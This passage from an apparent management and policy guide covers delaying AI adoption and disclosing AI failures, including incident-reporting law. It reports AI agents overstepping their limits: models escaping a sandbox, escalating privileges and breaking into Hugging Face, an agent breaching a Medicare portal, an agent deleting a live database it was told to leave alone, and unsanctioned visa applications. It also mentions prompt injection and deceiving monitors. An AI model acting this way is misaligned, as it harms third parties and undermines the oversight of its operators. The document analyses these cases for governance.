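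Where waiting does save money, the managers can subtract the saving from *c*. In the original example, a saving of 0.5 would reduce the cost of waiting from 2 to 1.5 and the threshold for *q* from 0.375 to about 0.28. If the saving were larger than *c*, waiting would be the better choice even if no warning ever came.

The insurer's own bill will probably fall more slowly than Epoch's figures. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that those figures don't measure average prices. In a comment on the Epoch article, Nils Lehr noted that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. Another commenter argued that the cost of finished work includes retries and people who check the results, and should fall much more slowly. If model fees make up $100,000 of a system's $1 million annual cost and the rest goes on staff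 and software, a 13-fold drop in the fees would cut the total by only about 9 percent.

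## Managing a deliberate delay under competitive pressure

A company that has decided to wait may abandon the plan when a competitor announces that it uses AI, or may keep waiting long after its managers have forgotten the reason. To avoid both, the managers need to estimate what the delay costs and write down the conditions that will end it.

### What a company gives up by waiting

Lost profit is the easiest cost of delay to estimate. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, so most companies that waited during those years probably lost little profit.

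The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. If the forecast is right, a typical company that produces $20 million worth of goods and services a year would lose about $280,000 by delaying AI for a year, and less if it delayed only its riskiest uses. The forecast may be too low, though, because AI has improved a lot since they made it.

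Delay also has disadvantages that don't appear in the accounts. Using an AI system is the main way employees learn which parts of their work it gets wrong. A company that uses one also collects cases in which its staff corrected the system, and can use those cases to test the next product. A company that waits may lose customers to competitors that answer faster, and employees who want experience with AI to competitors that offer it.

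A waiting company can reduce some of these losses. The home insurer, for instance, could start recording how its employees decide difficult claims and why, so that it has good test cases when it buys a system. It could also ask departing customers and staff why they are leaving instead of assuming that AI was a factor. Paperwork will be slower only until the insurer adopts the system, but a customer who has signed a five-year contract with a competitor won't come back that soon.

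### Understanding failures without any experience

Waiting to learn from other organizations' AI failures can also make a company worse at learning from them. In a 1990 paper, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out the theory of absorptive capacity, a company's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in, and apply it.

An organization's ability to learn depends on what it already knows, so a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field can fall so far behind that it no longer notices important developments. Hiring experts only partly solves the problem, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the company's own procedures.

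Suppose a clinic reports that its AI assistant forgot a patient's allergy halfway through a long conversation. People who have worked with language models may suspect that the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model can handle at once, and test their own assistant on long conversations. People without that experience may see only a strange mistake by somebody else's software.

In the insurer's original example, waiting was worthwhile only if the chance of getting a useful warning and acting on it was above 37.5 percent. If inexperienced staff understand only half of the warnings they read, a useful warning would have to reach them more than 75 percent of the time.

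Cohen and Levinthal wrote about research and development, and a company that buys a finished AI product needs less expertise than one that builds its own. But their theory is a good reason for a company to use AI for some tasks while it delays the uses it is worried about.

### Early adopters' losses

The management professor Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play." Companies that adopt a major new technology often become less productive at first because they have to rearrange their work around it. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because productivity falls before it rises.

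*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern among US manufacturers. About 23 percent of factories used some form of AI by 2021. The researchers built an index of how much AI each factory used and adjusted for its size, industry, equipment, management and other technology. A factory one standard deviation higher on the index produced 1.33 percent less from the same labor, equipment and materials.

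Better-run factories may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the damage. The researchers therefore also compared factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with those whose managers didn't. This comparison isolates AI's effect if such expertise affects productivity only by leading a factory to use AI. By this method, the same increase in AI use reduced productivity by about 44 percent.

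McElheran and colleagues don't consider that figure typical. It applies to factories whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, not to digitally advanced ones that would have adopted it anyway. The figure is so large that the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because factories that used more AI also accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as expected during a difficult reorganization.

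The gains came later, between 2017 and 2021, when output per worker grew roughly 2 percent more at younger factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5 percent. But these figures cover only surviving companies, so they exclude any that the early losses ruined.

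The study also predates generative AI. The researchers didn't know exactly when each company had adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they couldn't work out how long the losses last. An office that starts using AI to draft letters has much less to reorganize than a factory does.

A company can't avoid the initial dip just by waiting, because it will still have to reorganize its own work. Suppose a system would lose a firm $400,000 in its first year, break even in the second and earn $600,000 a year after that. Over five years, adopting now would earn the firm $1.4 million. If it waits two years and then goes through the same dip, it earns $200,000 in the remaining three years, so the delay costs it $1.2 million. If it learns enough from others to halve the first-year loss and skip the break-even year, it earns $1 million, and the delay costs it only $400,000.

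The study suggests that a late adopter could make the dip smaller by keeping management practices that work. Older factories suffered most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning such practices, including regular performance reviews and investigations into the root causes of problems. The estimate isn't very stable, since the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at about a third. But a late adopter can easily continue its weekly review of problems after the new system arrives.

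### What the adoption figures can tell a manager

Between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the bureau's results, shows that the figure had reached 25.0 percent by November 1. In the European Union, about 20 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to official statistics reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

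Large companies are well ahead in adopting AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's data that an average of 40.7 percent of US firms with at least 250 employees used AI across the six surveys to early October 2026. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that adoption among the largest listed US companies had more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, and that technology companies were adopting AI far more aggressively than the rest.

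A change in a survey question can make competitors appear to be rushing to adopt AI. In September 2025, about 12 percent of large US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In February 2026, about 30 percent said so, but the bureau had since broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any part of the business. In October 2026, it changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order.

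Adoption figures also depend on what a survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), another Census Bureau study, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. The headline of EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) mentions only AI, but the figure is for "AI and AM."

The home insurer cannot use any of these figures to work out how many competitors let AI approve claims, because a firm counts as a user if even one employee uses AI to write advertisements.

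### Whether competitors' adoption changes decisions

Companies that adopt AI at the same time may be copying each other, or they may all be responding to the same price cut. To find out which, Cullen, Faia and colleagues ran an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey (*The Innovation Race*, 2025). They asked roughly 3,080 firms to estimate what share of similar companies used AI or robots, told a randomly chosen half the actual share, and then asked all of them about their plans for 2027.

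Firms had guessed too low by 24.6 percentage points on average. Those that learned the true figure expected more of their competitors to adopt, and the share planning to use robots rose from 37.6 to 44.3 percent. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by only 2.1 points, and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points. Either change could easily be due to chance.

Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, about half of the firms in the uninformed group already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase, though they doubt that this explains everything. Second, most AI users were still experimenting, while many robot users relied heavily on robots, so the news about robots may have seemed more urgent. They also warn that the experiment could have missed a modest effect on AI plans, perhaps one as large as the effect on robot plans.

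The information itself may have contributed, since firms received a single figure for AI and robots together, and a manufacturer might have thought it was mainly about robots.

A later experiment gave firms figures for AI alone and did find an effect. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve European countries in late 2025. Firms that learned how many similar companies had invested in AI planned to spend 10.13 percent of their investment on it, compared with 8.33 percent for the rest. Firms responded to figures about companies in their own country, but figures about companies in Germany, France and Italy had no detectable effect on firms elsewhere.

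The second experiment measured how much firms planned to spend on AI rather than whether they planned to use it, so it could detect changes among firms that had already decided to adopt. Together, the experiments suggest that competitors influence how much a company invests in AI more than whether it adopts AI. But both measured plans, which firms may not carry out. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with employers in the tax field, information about automation raised employers' plans to adopt AI by 9.4 points but had no detectable effect on the jobs they advertised.

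None of the European firms learned whether AI had worked for their competitors. A competitor's investment is some evidence that its managers expect AI to be profitable, but they may have invested only because they heard that others had.

Consultants and vendors, who earn money when companies stop waiting, add to the pressure. Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner's *The Second Mover Advantage*, a report by the consulting firm BCG, agrees that the earliest investors overpaid for technology that wasn't ready, but urges companies to go "all-in" now, before the chance to stand out disappears. Its evidence includes a survey in which companies that had integrated AI strategically were over four times as likely to see a significant effect on profit as those still running early pilots. But companies usually expand the pilots that worked, so success may have led to integration rather than the reverse.

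In the Jamaica Gleaner article *The 'Wait-and-See' AI strategy* (2026), the management consultant Francis Wade argues that companies could once make up for a lost year but no longer can. He writes that companies that delayed AI are already going bust, but he doesn't name any. His examples of companies that failed to act, such as Kodak and Blockbuster, come from earlier changes in technology. A manager who hears this claim could ask which companies waited, what they lost, and how anyone knows that delaying AI was the reason.

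### Laboratories racing to release models

AI laboratories face more pressure than most of their customers because they sell AI. Roodman and Bye found that prices for a new level of performance fall fastest at first. A laboratory that releases a model several months after a rival may therefore be able to charge only a fraction of the rival's original price.

A laboratory also learns less by waiting than the insurer does. The insurer can watch other companies use the product it plans to buy, but nobody outside the laboratory has used its unreleased model. The laboratory has to find most of that model's faults through its own tests, although it can learn what to test for from the failures of rivals' models, as Anthropic did in July 2026.

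Much of the harm from releasing or testing a model too early may fall on outsiders, such as the organizations that models broke into that summer. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will therefore not wait long enough. A laboratory can delay its most dangerous work while continuing to compete, as Anthropic did when it paused some of its training.

If waiting hurts a laboratory mainly because customers go to rivals, each laboratory would lose much less if they all waited together than if it waited alone. But each would need some way to check that the others were waiting.

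### A procedure for waiting

A deployer can manage a deliberate delay in six steps:

1. List the possible uses of AI, and classify each by how much a failure would cost and how easily the organization could undo it.
2. Adopt the cheap, reversible uses early, partly to gain experience.
3. Write down the conditions that each of the other uses must meet.
4. Name one person to watch for the evidence, and give that person time to do it.
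5. Run small trials that can't do much harm.
6. Set a date for a decision.

Suppose a hospital is considering two tools. One listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The other, a triage tool, ranks emergency department patients by how urgently they need treatment.

Doctors correct and sign every note the note-taking tool writes, and the hospital could switch the tool off the same day. But a doctor in a hurry might still sign a note with the wrong dose. To make this less likely, the hospital requires doctors to check drugs, doses and allergies against the prescription record. The hospital can treat the tool as a low-risk, reversible use only if doctors make this check.

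Ten doctors volunteer for an eight-week trial of an AI tool that drafts patient notes. Before the trial starts, a reviewer checks 200 notes the doctors wrote themselves and finds important errors in 12. Later, 9 out of 200 AI-drafted notes have important errors after the doctors have signed them. Without the first count, nine notes with errors would look alarming. The difference is too small to show that the tool is more accurate, but there is no sign that it is much worse. If the tool saves two minutes a patient and each doctor sees 20 patients a day, the ten doctors together save 400 minutes a day, which the hospital would lose by waiting.

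The triage tool belongs in the other group. If it ranks a very sick patient too low, the hospital can't undo the harm, and nurses who rely on it for a year may become worse at ranking patients themselves. The hospital therefore sets five conditions:

- Three similar emergency departments have used the tool for a year and shared how many urgent patients it ranked too low.
- The hospital has talked to a customer that stopped using it, or the vendor has confirmed in writing that there are none.
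- In a silent trial at the hospital, the tool has missed no more urgent patients than the nurses did.
- The vendor has agreed to report serious failures at other hospitals and to announce changes to the model in advance.
- Nurses have shown that they can run a shift without it.

A senior emergency nurse gets half a day a week to collect the evidence. She searches for failures of systems with the same purpose, whoever made them, and calls the other hospitals every three months. She also follows the note-taking trial, because if the triage tool uses patients' earlier notes, a mistake by the note-taking tool could cause a triage error.

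The hospital can run the silent trial without waiting for anyone else. The tool ranks real patients, but the staff treating them don't see the rankings, so it can't affect their care. About 2 percent of the department's 40,000 patients a year, or 200 in three months, turn out to have needed immediate treatment. Suppose the nurses ranked 20 of those 200 too low and the tool ranked 16 too low. That meets the condition, but the difference could easily be chance, so the hospital still needs results from elsewhere. If the tool had ranked 50 too low, the hospital could have rejected it at once.

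It also matters which patients the nurses and the tool each missed. Suppose only four patients were missed by both. If nurses followed the tool, it would catch 16 patients they had missed but miss 12 they had caught. If the hospital instead used whichever ranking was more urgent, only four of the 200 would be ranked too low, but there would be more false alarms, which would make other patients wait longer.

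The hospital can also use this trial to estimate the harm a delay might do. The nurses missed 20 urgent patients in three months, or 80 a year at that rate, while the combined method missed four, or 16 a year. A year's delay could leave 64 more urgent patients waiting longer than they should, so waiting isn't automatically the safe choice. The hospital should set its decision date with those patients in mind, perhaps a month after the other hospitals expect to have a full year of results.

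Suppose a neighboring hospital announces that it has started using the triage tool, and a board member points out that a quarter of health care businesses use AI. Kent Applied gives a figure of 25.3 percent, but that covers any use of AI in businesses ranging from doctors' offices to child care. The neighbor's announcement doesn't meet any of the five conditions either. However, the nurse can now call that hospital and ask how many urgent patients the tool has missed there.

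On the chosen date, the hospital adopts the tool, rejects it, or extends the delay once. To extend the delay, somebody has to name the missing evidence, who will supply it, and when. If nobody does, the hospital drops the project so that the delay can't continue by default.

### How a delay goes wrong

A delay can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Managers may postpone the decision meeting or add a new condition whenever the tool meets an old one. Wade describes companies that set up pilots and task forces during a delay without changing how they make decisions. A good test is to ask what evidence the company received in the past three months and which condition it affected. If nobody can answer, the company has stopped watching and should either resume or admit that it has decided not to adopt.

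While an organization delays adopting AI, its staff may be using it without permission. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but about 41 percent of people in another survey said they used generative AI for work. The gap is partly because large firms adopt more often and employ more people. But firms that reported using AI accounted for only 32 percent of employment, and not all of their employees use it, so some of the 41 percent probably worked for companies that had reported no use. These workers may still have had permission, since the person who answered for the company may not have known about their use.

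Unapproved use exposes the hospital to AI failures but leaves it no records to learn from. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot may also have broken privacy rules. The hospital can look for signs of unapproved use in visits to AI websites from its network, though it won't see what people do on their own phones. It can also check whether a doctor's notes have suddenly become much longer and more polished. An anonymous survey would probably uncover more unapproved use, especially if it asks which task people needed help with. If many doctors say they needed help writing notes, the hospital should offer them the approved tool sooner.

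A supplier can also end the delay by adding AI to software the hospital already uses. An update to the emergency department's record system might put a suggested urgency score beside each patient's name. Nurses would start to notice the score, and the hospital would have adopted AI triage without testing it. McElheran and colleagues worried that factory managers might overlook AI inside their equipment and software, so they asked about it both by the job it did and by the type of technology.

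The first signs that a supplier has added AI to its software are often a feature nobody requested, a line in the update notes or new contract terms about how the supplier uses data. The hospital can require suppliers to leave new AI features off until it approves them. After each update, someone should also enter a made-up patient and look for scores, summaries or suggestions that weren't there before.

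## Deciding what to disclose about your own failures

A company whose AI system has just failed has information that other companies need. Suppose the home insurer's assistant gave customers an old claim deadline for three weeks. The insurer knows which document was out of date, who should have replaced it, and why the monthly check missed the error. Other insurers could use this information, but some are competitors and none will pay for it.

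### The case for keeping quiet, and against it

An account of a failure that helps other organizations learn also helps people who want to sue. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which are the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor has to establish. The report may also reveal how the company's product works, and it will embarrass somebody.

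Suppose publishing a full account would cost the insurer $500,000, mostly in extra claims from customers, and would save 20 other insurers $100,000 each. The others would save $2 million in total, but the insurer would be $500,000 worse off.

The sum changes if the failure might come out anyway. If exposure by somebody else would cost the insurer $2 million, because it would then seem to have hidden the problem, silence is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. (The customers who got the wrong deadline need to hear about it in either case. The choice here is about everyone else.)

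The chance that a failure will become public anyway depends mostly on whether an outsider noticed it. Hugging Face had already announced that its systems had been broken into when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have expected the story to stay secret. A company whose agent tried to delete live data but was stopped by a permission check can be almost certain that no outsider will find out. Voluntary disclosures will therefore tend to overrepresent failures with outside victims relative to near misses.

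One reason to publish anyway is reciprocity. If all 21 insurers had one such failure a year and published it, each would lose $500,000 by publishing and save $2 million by reading the others' accounts. But an insurer that published nothing would save the same $2 million and lose nothing, so the arrangement is stable only if the others can shut out a member that doesn't contribute.

Another reason to disclose a failure is to influence how it is reported. Air Canada never explained why its chatbot gave a wrong answer, and many readers now take other people's guesses as fact. A company that publishes first can at least get the known facts into the first reports, but it may have to withdraw its explanation later, as Anthropic did in September.

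Disclosure can also earn trust, though less reliably than companies might hope. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, but the police still criticized the delay. Concealment also carries a legal risk in the United States. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue a company that misrepresents its systems' safety by hiding known weaknesses. The insurer would increase this risk if it kept advertising its assistant as accurate after finding the error.

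### Legal duties in December 2026

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. A developer that finds something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public unless there has been a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or some other event that an existing law covers. The rules that do exist differ in what triggers them and in who gets to read the result:

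| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authority | Not automatically |
| EU AI Act and code, largest general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | EU AI Office | Not automatically |
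| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours | A state office | Not automatically |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it does | Investors | Yes |
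| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Partly |
| US federal guidance | A control incident or near miss | None; it is voluntary | Affected parties, government, the public | Partly |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes certain harms, so near misses don't count. The harm can be a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

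Article 73 of the Act applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for ranking emergency patients, such as the triage tool in the last section. The provider, usually the developer, has to report serious incidents, and a hospital that discovers one has to tell the provider immediately. These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. A hospital buying such a tool now can't count on the law to make the vendor report, so it should put that duty in the contract.

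The rules for the largest general-purpose models started earlier. Their providers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice must follow their first report with updates every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, which is close to what another developer would want to read, but they go to the regulator.

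California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
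3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This part leaves out evaluations designed to elicit such behavior.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth part can apply before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final version adopts California's definition.

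Most deployers fall outside these rules. The home insurer didn't build a frontier model, and an assistant that answers questions about home insurance isn't on the EU's high-risk list. But if the assistant showed one customer another's address and bank details, state data-breach laws could apply, and the insurer would have to notify people as it would after any other leak. If the insurer is publicly traded and the breach is large enough to matter to investors, it would also have four business days to publish the breach's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business.

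Companies in critical sectors such as banking and energy may soon face more reporting requirements. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported for Infosecurity Magazine that the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act was expected to move forward soon, but that important details were still uncertain in late September.

### The federal definition of a control incident

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on failures that most of these laws miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI."

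In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise human oversight mechanisms or the limits its operator had set on the task. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

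The word "uninstructed" excludes attacks like EchoLeak, where an attacker hides commands in an email and an AI assistant obeys them, because the guidance treats the attacker as having instructed the assistant. The agencies also distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its data is the target, though one event can be both.

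Some of the earlier cases are easy to sort by this definition. Replit's agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, which looks like a control incident. Claude's real visa applications look like one too, because the model was supposed to stay on a practice site. The Air Canada chatbot gave a wrong answer but didn't exceed any limit on its task.

The blocked deletion in the section on near misses is harder to classify. The agent correctly followed its settings file, but the file was wrong. An engineer could reasonably say that the operator had instructed the deletion, so it wasn't even a control near miss, although the company nearly lost half a day's orders. A company that copies the federal definition into its own rules should therefore keep a broader one for its internal reviews.

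The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance also recommends that companies give outsiders a channel for reporting misbehavior by the companies' agents. This takes few resources, and any deployer could do the same.

### What the White House has asked for since

President Trump's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to build a system for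 laboratories to report breaches and other problems. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

A month later the task force changed its approach. On November 12 its officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer so that AI companies would report serious incidents. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes this to an unnamed official, who said that the old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

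Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Michael was still working on national reporting standards at the time of that meeting. So the task force had demanded prompt disclosure and then recommended leniency for it, but had not yet made either a binding rule.

A company can't rely on the November advice for protection. Advice to agencies doesn't bind them as a statute would, and it doesn't stop customers, shareholders or state officials from suing. An older protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was also in doubt, because as of mid-November it was due to expire in December. The act shields some of the monitoring companies do to defend their networks and supports their sharing of information about digital threats.

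### OpenAI's July incident under these rules

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the rules, because commentators reached different answers for different places.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable in the EU, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. Whether it was reportable under the Act's definition alone is debatable, because the definition requires actual harm, and taking test answers from a database isn't obviously "serious harm to property." If the models had also taken customers' personal data, the breach of data-protection law might have been enough, but in July it was unclear whether they had.

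The code of practice is much clearer. It lists cyberattacks involving a model among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a company must report within five days. OpenAI had signed the code, but Meta, whose model also broke into another company, had declined to.

Bastians and Herbosch add that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason may be that the text of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was apparently already on the market, but another was not. If the unreleased model alone had escaped, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. This gap is serious because laboratories do their riskiest testing before release.

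California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report that its models had escaped their sandbox, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

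The conclusion is probably right, but the wording of the law supports it for a different reason. The first three parts of the definition require far more harm than is known to have occurred. Only the fourth part, which doesn't require harm, has an exclusion for evaluations, and it covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the exclusion may not have applied.

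The answer depends on whether the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. They exploited an unknown flaw in a software service, gave themselves more privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. In ordinary language, that is breaking out rather than deception. If they had also disguised their activity to fool OpenAI's monitors, and the disguise showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the fourth part might have applied. A lawyer for a laboratory in OpenAI's position should therefore check the logs for deception before deciding that the evaluation exempts the laboratory.

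The result would be the same under New York's law as under California's, because both use the same definition, but New York's hadn't taken effect yet. Under the federal guidance, published three months later, the event would count as a control incident. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

If personal data had leaked, breach laws might have required Hugging Face to notify people, even though the models belonged to OpenAI. The two companies would then have needed information from each other, because Hugging Face knew what the intruder had accessed and OpenAI had the models' records.

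### Published cases and private sharing

OpenAI has published more than the law seems to require. By October 16, 2026, it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). That is a large number for one company, but the disclosures came late, and anyone who could have used a lesson from May had to wait until the summer or fall. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

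In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

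Those two judgments are compatible. For about three months, the government couldn't look for the weakness the agent had used, check whether anyone else had used it, or save records that its systems might delete on a schedule. OpenAI could not have known that the effects would stay minor during that time. An organization should therefore decide when to notify a victim based on what the victim might need to do, not on how much harm the organization has seen so far.

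Laboratories can also warn each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

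- flaws that somebody could exploit, such as "jailbreaks," which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or their plans for responding to incidents. Sharing through the Forum reduces some of the risks of disclosing failures. Rivals may not use the information to build a better product, the public doesn't see it, and the Forum has arrangements to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. The small membership also makes reciprocity easier, because six companies can notice if one of them never contributes.

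The Forum calls its first year promising and reports that shared information led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. It gives no examples, and it is describing its own members' work. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that it was unclear exactly how companies were using the agreement. It also found no framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

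The three categories also fit some failures better than others. Models that escape from a sealed test have shown a dangerous capability, so OpenAI's incident fits. An internet connection that a contractor left open by mistake is a flaw in the test rather than the model, and a member might reasonably conclude that the agreement didn't cover it. Yet the other laboratories needed that warning most in July, and they got it from the contractor.

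The home insurer can't join the Forum, and its members would have little interest in a deployer's failures. The insurer could propose a similar agreement to a few other insurers, with the same limits on use. Lawyers would need to check the agreement first, because competitors who meet to discuss their products can easily break competition law.

### Three separate delays

The months a company takes to disclose a failure may combine three delays with different causes: the time it takes to notice the failure, then to tell those affected, and finally to tell everyone who could learn from it.

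In two of the cases that Anthropic disclosed, one in July and one in October, most of the delay was in noticing:

| | Event to detection | Detection to first notice to those affected | First notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest break-in disclosed in July | About three months, from April to late July | Three days | Three days |
| Claude's false police tip | More than two months, from July 18 to late September | Up to about two weeks | Days |

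OpenAI may have been unaware of the Medicare breach for most of the three months between June and September, or it may have known for most of that time and said nothing. The difference matters in judging OpenAI, because a company that didn't know needs better monitoring, while one that knew and said nothing has a problem with its managers or its lawyers.

Legal deadlines for reporting a failure mostly don't shorten the time a company takes to notice it. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and the four business days in the securities rules start only when the company decides that the incident matters to investors. If a company takes 70 days to notice a failure and another 10 to report it, cutting the reporting time to 24 hours reduces the total from 80 days to 71. A strict deadline on its own could even discourage a company from searching its records for failures,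 because the deadline doesn't begin until the company finds one.

A company needs different people to shorten each delay. Engineers can shorten the first by monitoring agents as they work and searching old logs whenever another company reports a failure. To shorten the second, someone needs to know whom to call and have the authority to call a victim before a full investigation is finished. Anthropic still hadn't reached one of the affected organizations when it published its July report.

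The third delay is sometimes justified. If an agent has found a flaw that nobody has fixed, a public account would help attackers find it. The company can still warn the software's maker at once, and it can often publish the general condition ("our test could reach the internet") without describing the flaw. Waiting for a complete explanation is a weaker reason to delay, because a company can publish the facts first and the cause later, as long as it labels any early explanation as provisional. The Forum does warn that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to give the root cause before anyone has found it.

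### Writing the account

The insurer should start with the customers affected by its old deadline. On the day it confirms the error, it can search the assistant's logs for everyone who asked about deadlines during the three weeks, give them the correct date, and honor the old one for any customer who relied on it. Honoring it also prevents most of the lawsuits that a candid account might otherwise invite, because a customer who has lost nothing has little to sue for.

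The insurer should tell the vendor next. The vendor can check whether other customers' assistants also read from old documents and warn those customers without naming the insurer.

The account for other companies can be short. Readers need to know what job the assistant did, what it could read, which condition led to the error, which check missed it, how many answers the assistant gave, how many were wrong, and what the insurer has changed. The insurer should mark each cause as known or suspected. The total number of answers is easy to leave out, but readers need it to work out an error rate.

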